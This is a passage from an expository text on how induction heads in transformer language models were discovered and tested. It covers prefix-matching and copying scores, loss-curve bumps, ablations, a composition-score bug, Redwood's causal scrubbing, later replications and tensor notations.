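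Identifying an induction head requires both the prefix-matching score and the copying score. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. These heads attend to the same place as an induction head but make the model less likely to predict the token there. Someone looking only at heat maps would mistake them for induction heads.

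The scores also revealed heads that nobody could yet explain from the weights, including three in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

When the translation head is given the same sentence in English, French and German, the stripe in its attention pattern is not straight, because the languages order their words differently. The pattern-matching head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line has a month or a colour, and an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65 percent of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type. Olsson and colleagues write that they could not fully reverse-engineer such heads, so observation revealed more about them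 than the algebra did.

Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, showed that outsiders could use the definition too. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, he reports applying it to the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and finding likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards. When he gave GPT2-XL the *Harry Potter* paragraph twice, almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that followed it in the first copy in one of these heads.

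Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of pointer arithmetic, which relies on Q-composition. A search for large K-composition could miss a head that works this way, but the behavioural test would detect it.

### The bump in the loss curve

The other evidence comes from watching models train. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with one training run each. The models were small ones of one to six layers (with and without MLPs), six full-scale ones with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and some with a modified architecture. The team saved 200 copies of each small model during training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one.

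"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, in nats. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A typical correct token therefore went from being at most 1.16 times as likely at position 500 as at position 50 to about 1.5 times as likely. In the small models, the change came somewhat earlier, between about 1 and 3 billion tokens.

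The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump there. Loss normally falls more slowly as training goes on, but at the bump it briefly falls faster. Olsson and colleagues say this happens nowhere else in training. The loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would barely affect it. A visible bump therefore suggests that the model has changed how it predicts many tokens.

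One-layer models had no bump in their loss curve. They formed no induction heads and never developed much in-context learning. The loss curves of the deeper small models first separated from the one-layer curve at the bump.

The training schedule seems unlikely to have caused the change. A planned reduction in weight decay came at about 5 billion tokens, too late to explain the change in the small models. The learning rate was still increasing until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the period when those models changed, but the one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump in their loss curves. Small models trained only on books also went through the change.

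### What changed in the model's predictions

A bump in the loss curve shows that something happened, but not what. To find out, Olsson and colleagues split the average loss into the losses on individual tokens. For every saved copy of every model, they recorded the loss on one token from each of 10,000 texts. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists of 10,000 losses differ most, to draw each model's training as a path in two dimensions. The paths of the deeper models turned sharply during the window, while the one-layer model's did not.

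In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, most of the large changes during the window involved repeated tokens. The model got much better at predicting "leys" in "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted it again. This mistake is as informative as the improvement, because learning more about English names would not explain it.

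Olsson and colleagues treat the paragraph as an illustration rather than systematic evidence. Still, someone who had never plotted an attention head could conclude from it that the model had learned to continue repeated sequences. They would then have a good reason to give the model repeated text and look for the heads responsible. Investigating the bump in the loss curve could therefore lead to induction heads without path expansion.

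### Removing heads

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only form at the same time as it improves, Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations, each time removing one head from a trained model and measuring the losses again. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads took away almost all of the in-context learning. Removing most other heads increased the measured amount of in-context learning. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted either by ordinary prediction or from earlier context, so damaging ordinary prediction leaves more for context to contribute.

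For each of the 10,000 tokens, they also compared how much the loss changed between the start and end of the window with how much it changed when they removed a given head. For induction heads, the two changes tended to go in opposite directions, as if removing the head undid the change that occurred during the window.

The evidence gets weaker as models get larger. This is how Olsson and colleagues grade their own case.

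| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

There are no ablations for the full-scale models because they would take too much computation. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test takes longer, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 21 times as much computation. The results are also harder to interpret in models with MLPs. An MLP might normally use the outputs of two heads but still work with only one, so removing either head alone would make that head look unimportant.

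Olsson and colleagues list other reasons for caution. With only about 15 saved copies of each large model, two changes can seem simultaneous when they are not. The amount of in-context learning stayed at about 0.4 nats after the window, but the mechanisms behind it could have changed. The most important objection here is that models may learn during the window to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one result among several, and in a large model the others might together contribute more to in-context learning.

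One head in the six-layer attention-only model was not an induction head and had no known function, but removing it also looked like undoing the change.

### Why the previous-token head looks unimportant

So far our researcher knows what induction heads do, when they form and how much they matter. These methods have not revealed that an induction head depends on a previous-token head. On a heat map, a previous-token head has a stripe next to the diagonal, but the stripe doesn't show which later heads use its output, or for what. The researcher would naturally suppose that the head helps with common word pairs and triples.

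The main ablation results in the 2022 paper could not reveal the induction heads' dependence on the previous-token head either, because Olsson and colleagues froze the attention patterns while removing each head, a method they call pattern-preserving ablation. An induction head therefore still attends to the right place when the previous-token head is removed.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only models to label images of handwritten characters, given two labelled examples in the same sequence. When they held the second layer's recorded attention patterns and values fixed and removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output, accuracy fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent. This showed, as intended, that the second layer produces the answers. But a reader who overlooked what was held fixed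 might conclude that the first layer was useless, even though the induction heads need it to find the right label.

### Could ablation have revealed the dependence?

A full ablation would probably have identified the first-layer head that the induction head depends on. It sets a head's output to zero and lets everything downstream change, including the attention patterns. Without the previous-token head, the second layer's keys would no longer contain the preceding token, and the induction head's stripe should fade or vanish. A two-layer model with 12 first-layer heads would need only 12 runs on a repeated random sequence to test each one. To find out whether the induction head uses this information through its keys or its queries, one could then remove the previous-token head's output from only the keys or only the queries. This requires knowing how an attention head works, but not how to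 expand a product of layers.

A researcher without the algebra would have been more likely to simply delete a head and see what breaks, since that is the obvious experiment. The ablation that preserves attention patterns comes from the theory, because in an attention-only model it subtracts exactly the terms of the path expansion that contain the head. Olsson and colleagues describe the possibility of such an ablation as a surprising application of their earlier work.

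Redundancy could still hide the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads. Singh and colleagues used attention patterns to identify three previous-token heads in their model's first layer. Their ablations showed that each was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance, so deleting one might have had little effect because the others could take over. The induction heads were also redundant. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, but that head reached about 98 percent accuracy alone when every other second-layer head was switched off. Singh and colleagues warn against relying on experiments that only remove components, and recommend also testing what a head can do by itself.

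The work by Singh and colleagues is the best available evidence that plots and ablations can show how induction heads rely on previous-token heads. But it isn't a fair test of whether these methods would have led someone to discover that connection, because the researchers already knew about it from the Anthropic papers and went looking for previous-token heads.

### Could the one-layer comparison have revealed it?

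The absence of induction heads from one-layer models is a strong hint, but only a hint, that layers have to work together. Olsson and colleagues call it pretty weak evidence, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. For instance, a two-layer model also has twice as many heads, and ruling out that explanation would require training a one-layer model with 24 heads.

The comparison is much more useful once we know that one layer is not enough because a token's key in a one-layer model contains nothing about the token before it. In a deeper model, attention in an earlier layer must have put that information there, because only attention can move information between positions. This reasoning does not need the expansion, since Olsson and colleagues explain the need for an earlier head in a footnote, in three sentences and without a formula.

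A previous-token head is then an obvious candidate, since earlier research had already reported such heads in many language models. Pointer arithmetic is another possible explanation in models whose residual stream carries position vectors, and a full ablation could decide between the two. So in a small model, a researcher could have found the dependence without writing down a path expansion. They would have needed to suspect that the stripe had a cause in an earlier layer, and the one-layer comparison gives a reason to suspect this.

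This would be far harder in a large model. The 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,600 heads, and several of them may supply the same information. The expansion does not make the task easy either, because the number of paths grows even faster than the number of heads, and the MLPs interrupt the paths.

### How later studies explain their formation

Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that point. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, it does not show that the ability developed because the circuit formed. Showing that requires intervening during training.

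Singh and colleagues used "clamping", which means holding chosen activations at set values throughout training. They identified three parts of the induction circuit that each develop smoothly, and suggest that their interaction produces the sudden change. This could happen if success requires all three parts. For example, if each improves steadily from 0.2 to 0.8, their product rises from 0.008 to 0.51. One of the three parts copies the label to the output, which most earlier work had assumed was easy.

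Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly takes the behavioural definition for granted and asks about timing and causes. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured prefix-matching scores on 50 random tokens repeated once, and recorded when the highest score began to climb. If B is the number of texts in each training step and C the length of each text in tokens, the number of training tokens needed is about

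N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Doubling B therefore raises the number of tokens by about 55 percent but lowers the number of training steps by 23 percent. The predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

The formula may not apply to every training setup. For the small models of 2022, it gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, well before the window of 1 to 3 billion. Those models trained on longer texts than any Aoyama and colleagues used, and their learning rate was still rising at that stage. The formula also marks only the start of the climb, not the whole change.

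The training data also affect whether induction heads form. With natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads when texts were 16 tokens or shorter. Lieberum had seen models learn induction easily from synthetic texts of only four tokens, and suspected that the limit depended on how useful induction was for the data, not on the model. The newer results support him. When more of the training texts contained repeated word pairs, the scores rose more steeply, although they did not start to rise significantly earlier.

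The sharp change does not seem to come from a special batch of data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to the training samples that contributed most to forming them, and finds these samples spread evenly across training. In one experiment, induction heads still developed without 95 percent of the samples in the window of sudden change. The paper proposes that the samples' influence accumulates steadily until it reaches a threshold. Like the clamping experiments, this suggests that the model builds the circuit for some time before the bump, which marks when the circuit starts to reduce the loss.

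*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) followed the scores in more detail, training a 14-million-parameter model and saving it every 100 steps. The scores of the heads that became induction heads began to rise just before the model's losses on repeated groups of tokens became more closely linked to one another.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tested every head at each of ten points in the training of three models with about 1 billion parameters. Induction appeared early in all three, but the heads responsible changed a good deal afterwards, and even dominant heads lost the induction pattern. The loss curve doesn't show these changes, because the model can still do induction. So an induction head in a finished model may not be one of those that formed at the bump.

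*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) masks parts of the training loss so that copying does less to reduce it, and studies how more abstract kinds of in-context learning develop. This is one way to address the worry that induction heads and other abilities appear together only because both depend on combining layers.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) starts from the weights. It uses 19 numbers that summarize a simplified model's weights to describe how the model trains on a small task. Three of these numbers make up an induction head. When the model could change only those three, the head formed in almost the same way, and slightly faster. Prefix-matching scores could not have established this, because they measure whether a head has formed but not which parts of the weights had to change.

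## What the expansion added, and how well its measures held up

Elhage and colleagues used the expanded terms to measure how strongly heads read one another's output, to check how induction heads work, and to test whether virtual attention heads matter. Most of these measurements have held up, but a bug distorted the one they used to identify the induction heads.

### The composition score

For K-composition between a first-layer head h1 and a second-layer head h2, the composition score is

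‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the two separate norms prevents a pair of heads from scoring high just because their weights are large. The Q-composition score replaces W_QK^h2 with its transpose, and the V-composition score replaces W_QK^h2 with W_OV^h2.

In the simplest case, each head in the pair uses a single direction in the residual stream. The score is then the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction the first head writes to and the direction the second head reads from. It is 1 if the directions are the same, about 0.71 if they are 45 degrees apart, and 0 if they are at right angles.

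Real heads have 64 dimensions, so even a high score is a small number. Suppose two heads use all their dimensions equally. If the second head reads exactly the 64 directions that the first writes to, the score is 1/8, or 0.125. If the two sets of directions are unrelated, the score is typically 1/√768, or about 0.036. Since unrelated heads don't score zero, Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. Most heads scored much lower than random matrices, which suggests that they largely don't read the directions that other heads write to.

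In the two-layer model, only K-composition stood out above this baseline, and only with one first-layer head. That head attends mainly to the previous token, and less strongly to the present token and the token two back. The second-layer heads that read its output are the induction heads. The remaining heads didn't seem to compose substantially, so Elhage and colleagues regarded them as roughly a larger collection of skip-trigram heads. They speculated that a couple of induction heads help a small model more than the skip-trigram heads they replace, and that other kinds of composition don't help enough to replace skip-trigram heads.

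The score covers only the weights in the middle of a term, not the first-layer head's attention pattern. A high score can show that an induction head builds its keys from another head's output, but not that this output describes the previous token. To establish that, Elhage and colleagues had to look at where the first-layer head attends.

### The eigenvalue test

If Elhage and colleagues' explanation of induction heads is right, the OV circuit should have mostly positive eigenvalues because it has to copy the attended token. The matrix in the induction term should too, because it has to match identical tokens. They calculated the eigenvalue score for both matrices and plotted each head as a point. All the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both scores are high.

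Elhage and colleagues selected these heads for their K-composition, but they argue that this does not make their reasoning circular, because strong K-composition is no reason to expect positive eigenvalues and does not require the OV circuits to copy.

We can check the first part of this reply by reversing the sign of every entry in an induction head's W_QK. The composition score stays the same, because squaring the entries removes their signs. But every eigenvalue of the induction term changes sign, so an eigenvalue score of 1 becomes −1, and the head now attends away from the tokens it used to attend to. So the eigenvalue test could have failed even for heads with very high composition scores.

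The result still covers only a few heads in one model. Olsson and colleagues later made a broader comparison in small attention-only models. A head's prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens correlated well with the eigenvalues of its previous-token QK term, and its copying score correlated well with the eigenvalue score of its OV circuit. Their comparison avoids the circularity because they measured the heads' behaviour separately from the weights and did not select the heads for K-composition.

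Olsson and colleagues conclude that, at least in some cases, one can identify induction heads from a model's parameters, much as a programmer might recognize an algorithm in source code. But a programmer has to know an algorithm to recognize it, and a researcher using the eigenvalue test has to know which term to examine and what kind of matrix to expect there. The test is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but weaker evidence that someone could have discovered the mechanism by using it.

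### Removing terms by order

The composition scores showed no significant V-composition, so Elhage and colleagues left the virtual attention heads out of their analysis. But a two-layer model has 144 of them, and many small effects could add up to a large one. To check, they needed to remove all the virtual heads at once.

An ordinary ablation can't remove a virtual head. A researcher can set a regular head's output to zero because the model computes that output as it runs. The model never computes a virtual head's output separately, since virtual heads appear only when one multiplies out the layers. Running the multiplied-out model would be extremely slow, and exponentially slower with more layers.

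Elhage and colleagues found a way to get the same result by running the original model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern. All later runs use these saved patterns.
2. Run the model again, saving each head's output but adding zero to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
3. Run it a third time, again saving each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. Now the direct path and the single-head terms reach the logits.
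4. Repeat this with the outputs saved in step 3, which adds the virtual heads made of two heads.

To see why this works, we can replace the residual stream with a single number that starts at 1. The first-layer head adds 0.5 times whatever it reads, and the second-layer head adds 0.2 times whatever it reads. In a normal run, the first head turns 1 into 1.5, and the second head adds 0.3 to make 1.8.

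| Step | First head adds | Second head adds | Result | Terms included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Direct path |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | Direct path and single heads |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | All terms |

In step 3, the second head adds only 0.2 because its output is the one from step 2, when the first head had added nothing for it to read. The single-head terms therefore contribute 0.7 and the virtual head 0.1. Elhage and colleagues recorded the real model's loss at each step, and the differences between steps showed how much each group of terms improved the predictions.

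The virtual heads had only a small effect, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that someone trying to understand this model should focus on the direct path and the single-head terms. When they divided the single-head terms by layer, those in the second layer mattered most.

The saved attention patterns already include the effects of Q- and K-composition, so this result does not mean that the model hardly uses composition. Elhage and colleagues emphasize this limit and mention that variants of the method could isolate Q- or K-composition.

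Removing virtual heads is the measurement in the paper that depends most clearly on the algebra. Nobody would think of removing them without first expanding the product of layers, and attention plots don't show them. The experiment helped rule out an alternative, but it did not reveal the induction heads or how they work.

### The error in the composition score

After publishing the paper, Elhage and colleagues learned of a bug in the library they had written for multiplying chains of weight matrices. To save time, the library sometimes moved a matrix from one end of a chain to the other. This does no harm when calculating a trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) or nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same for AB and BA. But the library did it for the Frobenius norm too, which can change:

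```
A = | 0  1 |    B = | 1  0 |    AB = | 0  0 |    BA = | 0  1 |
    | 0  0 |        | 0  0 |         | 0  0 |         | 0  0 |
```

AB has a Frobenius norm of 0 and BA has one of 1, although both have only zero eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the code may have applied the rule for eigenvalues to singular values, which determine the norm.

For K-composition, the library should have calculated the norm of

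W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V

where W_Q and W_K belong to the second-layer head and W_O and W_V to the first-layer head. It calculated the norm of one of these products:

W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ  or  W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O

The correct product joins the two heads at one point, W_K W_O, which is large if the second head's keys read what the first head writes. The faulty products also contain W_V W_Qᵀ, which is large if the first head's values and the second head's queries read from the same part of the residual stream.

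An induction circuit has both of these links. The previous-token head copies a token's identity into a different part of the residual stream at the next position. The induction head uses that copy for its key and the present token's identity for its query. Two heads with only the first link could score high on the intended measure but low on the faulty one. According to Elhage and colleagues, the faulty measure therefore responded very strongly to induction heads and filtered out other kinds of composition.

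The bug affected only the diagram of composition between the heads. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but the diagram also shows some composition that the original missed. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues say this fits their earlier remark that induction heads in other models often use more than the minimal circuit.

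### Did the algebra pick out the heads?

The corrected score still links the induction heads to the previous-token head, so the claim that the weights can be used to identify induction heads still holds. But the correction removes the simple picture in which only one first-layer head took part in composition, and in only one kind. Elhage and colleagues had used that picture to describe the model as having only one narrow mystery. With the correct score, they would have had more links to explain and a less obvious place to start.

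The bug also makes it harder to judge their remark that K-composition originally led them to look at these heads. By accident, the score they were using picked out induction heads almost as if it had been designed to. If it helped Olah find the first induction heads, the discovery owed something to both the algebra and luck. If he already knew about them, the bug only made the published diagram neater. Either way, the original diagram is poor evidence that a general search for composition leads directly to induction heads.

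The worry about circularity also becomes somewhat more serious. The faulty score already measured whether the induction head's query and the previous-token head use the same information, which is close to what the eigenvalue test was meant to establish independently. But reversing the sign of W_QK also leaves the faulty score unchanged, so the main reply still works, because the test could have found eigenvalues that weren't positive.

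### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation in another way in 2022, by changing the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. Their smeared-key models replace each key with a mixture of itself and the previous token's key:

new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_{j−1}

During training, the model learns a separate mixing number s, between 0 and 1, for each head. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same.

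Suppose a head gives a score of 10 to a key from the same token as the present one and 0 to any other, and it learns to set s to 0.1. An earlier copy of the present token then scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the token after that copy scores 0.9 × 10 = 9. The head therefore attends to the following token about 3,000 times as strongly as to the copy, without any earlier head having to move information.

If one-layer models lack in-context learning mainly because they cannot form induction heads, the smeared keys should remove that obstacle. In deeper models, induction heads might form earlier, and in-context learning should then improve earlier too. If induction heads are only one of several major causes of in-context learning, some of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

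The one-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues rate this as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, where other mechanisms may also contribute. Smeared keys could also help a head use the previous token for purposes other than induction, so the experiment does not fully isolate induction.

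Did this prediction need the expansion? In the expanded attention scores, smearing amounts to putting a ready-made A^prev into the middle slot of the one-layer term:

Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E)

Olsson and colleagues explain the smearing experiment in words, saying that induction heads need keys that depend on the previous token and that smearing supplies them directly, although someone looking at the induction term could have arrived at the same experiment.

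That reasoning needs only the verbal mechanism and the distinction between keys and values. If the model mixed the values too, the head would copy a blend of two tokens. The distinction comes from analyzing a single head and doesn't require expanding two layers into paths. But Elhage and colleagues had already published the expansion by then, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the group would have reached the verbal explanation without it.

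### Redwood Research's replication

Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organization Redwood Research reported a replication in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. His group reliably found induction heads in its own two-layer attention-only models, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second.

To test whether these heads do what their names suggest, the group replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized version and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. For example, if removing a head raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.10, and the idealized version gives 3.02, the idealized version recovers 80 percent of the difference.

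| Idealized attention | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head attends only to the previous token | 99% |
| Induction head attends to the first token and to exact matches of the present token | about 65% |
| The same induction head also uses matches of two tokens in a row | a further 10% |

The previous-token head is therefore almost exactly what it appears to be. The simple description of the induction head is mostly right but incomplete. Even with longer matches, about a quarter of the difference remains unexplained.

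Scherlis also reports that K-composition with the previous-token head dominates the induction head's QK circuit. The previous-token head copies information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix maps it back to the usual token embedding. This result, from different models, independently confirms the main link in the 2021 paper. The OV circuit copies tokens, with some looser matching of tokens with similar meanings.

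### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research later tested the mechanism more strictly. Its *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a method for checking explanations of a network. A hypothesis about how the network does something implies that certain activations do not matter, so the researcher replaces them with activations from other inputs and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They found the induction heads by looking at the second layer's attention patterns on the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", and also picked out the previous-token head by eye. They already knew what to look for, but they did not need a composition score to find it.

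They then selected text ending in a token after which induction tends to be especially helpful. The model's loss on this text was 0.160. When they gave only the induction heads an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. An explanation of the induction heads has to account for this difference of 0.053.

Under the standard explanation, an induction head's queries and values come only from token embeddings, and its keys come only from the previous-token head. Redwood tested this by giving the induction heads the real text along those routes and unrelated text along all the others. If the explanation were complete, the loss would return to 0.160, but it fell only to about 0.194, 35 percent of the way.

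They then made the explanation less restrictive in several steps. The first three percentage columns in this table show how much of the difference they recovered when they restricted only one input, and the last shows the result when they restricted all three together.

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the routes in the standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
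| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns from unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with the real behaviour of the previous-token head and three other heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| The last three tokens again, but with those three heads treated as attending only to the present token in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

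The bottom row recovers slightly less than the one above it, but Redwood preferred it because it is more specific about what the heads do.

The standard explanation was weakest on the queries. Three first-layer heads often attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it. A first-layer head reads only embeddings, so attending to another copy of a token gives the same output as attending to the token itself. These heads therefore add a transformed version of the current token's embedding to the residual stream, which the induction heads use in their queries.

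The expanded attention scores include a term of the form A^self ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W, where A^self attends to the present token. This term counts as Q-composition combined with K-composition, but like the minimal induction term, it compares the present token with the token before the attended one. The expansion lists the two terms separately because they involve different weights. Someone who studied only the minimal term would understand what the head does but underestimate how many weights contribute to it.

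The 35 percent result comes from text chosen for a particular purpose and from replacing many activations at once, including some that hardly vary in normal use, so it does not show that the standard account of induction heads is 65 percent wrong. Redwood's researchers report that the low figure did not surprise them, and that some of the 2022 paper's authors guessed roughly the right number when they heard about the experiment.

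### Nanda's doubt about K-composition

The 2021 paper describes small two-layer models as often having only K-composition, and only between one first-layer head and some second-layer heads. When Daniel Filan asked about this on AXRP, Nanda said he thought the statement was "probably just wrong", referring to Redwood's causal scrubbing rather than the library bug.

His example is a newspaper headline, "Red cat found in Berkeley", repeated just before the article. At the second "in", the head does better if it matches the whole phrase "Red cat found in". Matching longer phrases like this requires Q-composition as well as K-composition, but not V-composition.

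Nanda added that he had not checked Redwood's results himself, and that Anthropic's, Redwood's and his own models differ in ways that might matter, such as how they represent position. He still considered the strict induction circuit correct and important, but thought it might not fully explain what happens.

Redwood's experiments and the corrected diagram come from different models, but in both the induction heads use more of the first layer than the original diagram suggested. The expansion allowed for this from the start, since 144 of its 169 terms combine Q- and K-composition. The mistake was in the measurement that seemed to show that the model did not use these terms.

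### Composition measures in larger models

Researchers still use the weights to look for links between heads, partly because the results do not depend on the choice of text. But the original composition score works poorly outside small models.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested the composition score on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with MLPs. Earlier research had already identified several pairs of heads that work together in this model, but they found that these pairs did not reliably score higher than random heads. They also cite Singh and colleagues' finding that the score is extremely noisy in larger models.

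One reason is that two heads may communicate through only one or two of their 64 dimensions. If two heads from the earlier example, which use all their dimensions equally, shared exactly one direction but were otherwise unrelated, their score would rise only from 0.036 to about 0.039. That increase would be easy to miss among the differences between trained heads.

Merullo and colleagues dealt with this by using singular value decomposition to split a head's matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. They calculated a separate composition score for each piece. In the example, the piece with the shared direction would score 0.125, while the others would stay at about 0.036.

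They tested this on the circuit for a task called indirect object identification. In "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice, inhibition heads use this information to turn a later "mover" head's attention away from "John", and the mover head copies "Mary".

For one inhibition head, a single piece's composition score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average of its pieces. The links from a duplicate-token head to the inhibition heads used two pieces. To test whether these pieces matter, Merullo and colleagues removed the highest-scoring piece from each inhibition head in turn. This generally reduced the mover head's preference for attending to "Mary" over "John" by 7 to 14 percent, but had little effect for one of the inhibition heads.

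The method also recovered a large part of the circuit from the weights alone. It pointed to four heads that no one had previously connected to the mover head. Merullo and colleagues could not yet identify a head's function from its weights, so they ran the model on ordinary text to investigate what those four heads do.

But the method did not work for induction heads. When Merullo and colleagues examined K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, no piece stood out. They don't explain why, but the reason may be that a previous-token head has to pass on more information. An inhibition head can signal "first name" or "second name" with a single direction, whereas a previous-token head has to identify one of about 50,000 tokens and probably spreads this over many directions. The improved score therefore fails on the same kind of link that Elhage and colleagues used the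 original score to demonstrate.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) proposes a different replacement, the projection kernel, which compares the subspace that one head writes to with the subspace that another reads from. It sums the squared cosines of the angles between them, so it depends only on how the subspaces overlap and ignores how strongly a head uses each direction. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, two 64-dimensional subspaces score 64 if they are identical and about 5.3 if they are unrelated.

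This may make it easier to compare heads whose weights are distributed differently. But it would not solve the problem of narrow channels, because sharing one direction exactly would raise the result only from about 5.3 to 6.2. When all of a head's directions have equal strength, the projection kernel and the composition score contain the same information.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads in GPT-2 small by how strongly a given head composes with them. For induction heads, the highest-ranked previous-token head had a median rank of 4 and appeared in 98 percent of the tests. This agrees with the 2021 mechanism, in a much larger model that also has MLPs. But duplicate-token heads ranked even higher, with a median of 2, and appeared in every test.

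These rankings combine queries, keys and values, so they do not show how the induction heads use the duplicate-token heads. They may use them for pointer arithmetic. The rankings also leave out the heads in the first layer. When *Every Component Is a Lookup* includes those heads, two more duplicate-token heads rank at the top, but they also do so on control texts. These two heads write to the residual stream at every position, so their high rank is not evidence that the model uses them for this task.

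## Whether the same algebra needed the Kronecker symbol

The composition score and the eigenvalue test, which Elhage and colleagues used to study induction heads, both use ordinary matrix products and do not contain ⊗. The symbol appears only in the expansions used to identify which products to examine. We can test whether those expansions depend on ⊗ by writing the same objects in other notations and seeing what becomes harder.

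### One head in five notations

Take a table x with a row for each position, and a head with attention pattern A and OV matrix W. Its output is (A ⊗ W)x, or A x Wᵀ in ordinary matrix notation. In index notation, entry a of the output at position i is

h_ia = Σ_j Σ_b A_ij W_ab x_jb

where i and j stand for positions, and a and b for entries of the vectors. In the earlier example with two positions, the second entry at the second position is 0.5 × 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 × 5 = 9, as before.

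Programmers write such sums as einsums, short for Einstein summation. According to *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), an einsum names the dimensions of its inputs and output, multiplies the inputs entry by entry, and sums over every dimension missing from the output. A head becomes

`einsum('ij,ab,jb->ia', A, W, x)`

Taken literally, the rule creates one product for every combination of i, j, a and b. With 2,048 positions and 768 dimensions, that is about 2.5 trillion products, the same as the number of entries in the block matrix A ⊗ W. A good program avoids this by combining two arrays at a time.

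The fifth notation is a diagram of shapes and lines, in a style that Roger Penrose introduced in 1971. Each line, or "leg", stands for an index, and joining two legs means summing over their shared index.

```
i ── A ── j ──┐
              x
a ── W ── b ──┘
```

Two legs remain free, so the output is a matrix. A and W are on separate lines and are not connected to each other. Taylor (2024) explains in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* that drawing two unconnected tensors next to each other means taking their tensor product. The diagram therefore needs no symbol for ⊗.

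All five forms keep position and content separate, but A x Wᵀ does so only by which side of x each matrix is on. *FuseMax* (2024), a paper on hardware for attention, avoids the ambiguity of the usual attention formula by rewriting it as einsums with a letter for each dimension.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" contains a notational error that doesn't affect its argument but that index letters on the matrices would have made easy to spot. Its table of definitions gives the token matrix t one row per position, but the paper gives the attention scores as tᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E t, which works as ordinary matrix multiplication only if each token is a column. With tokens as rows, the formula should be t W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E tᵀ.

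### Multiplying out layers

Suppose head h in the first layer feeds head g in the second. In ordinary notation, the second head's output contains

A^g (A^h x W_hᵀ) W_gᵀ = (A^g A^h) x (W_g W_h)ᵀ

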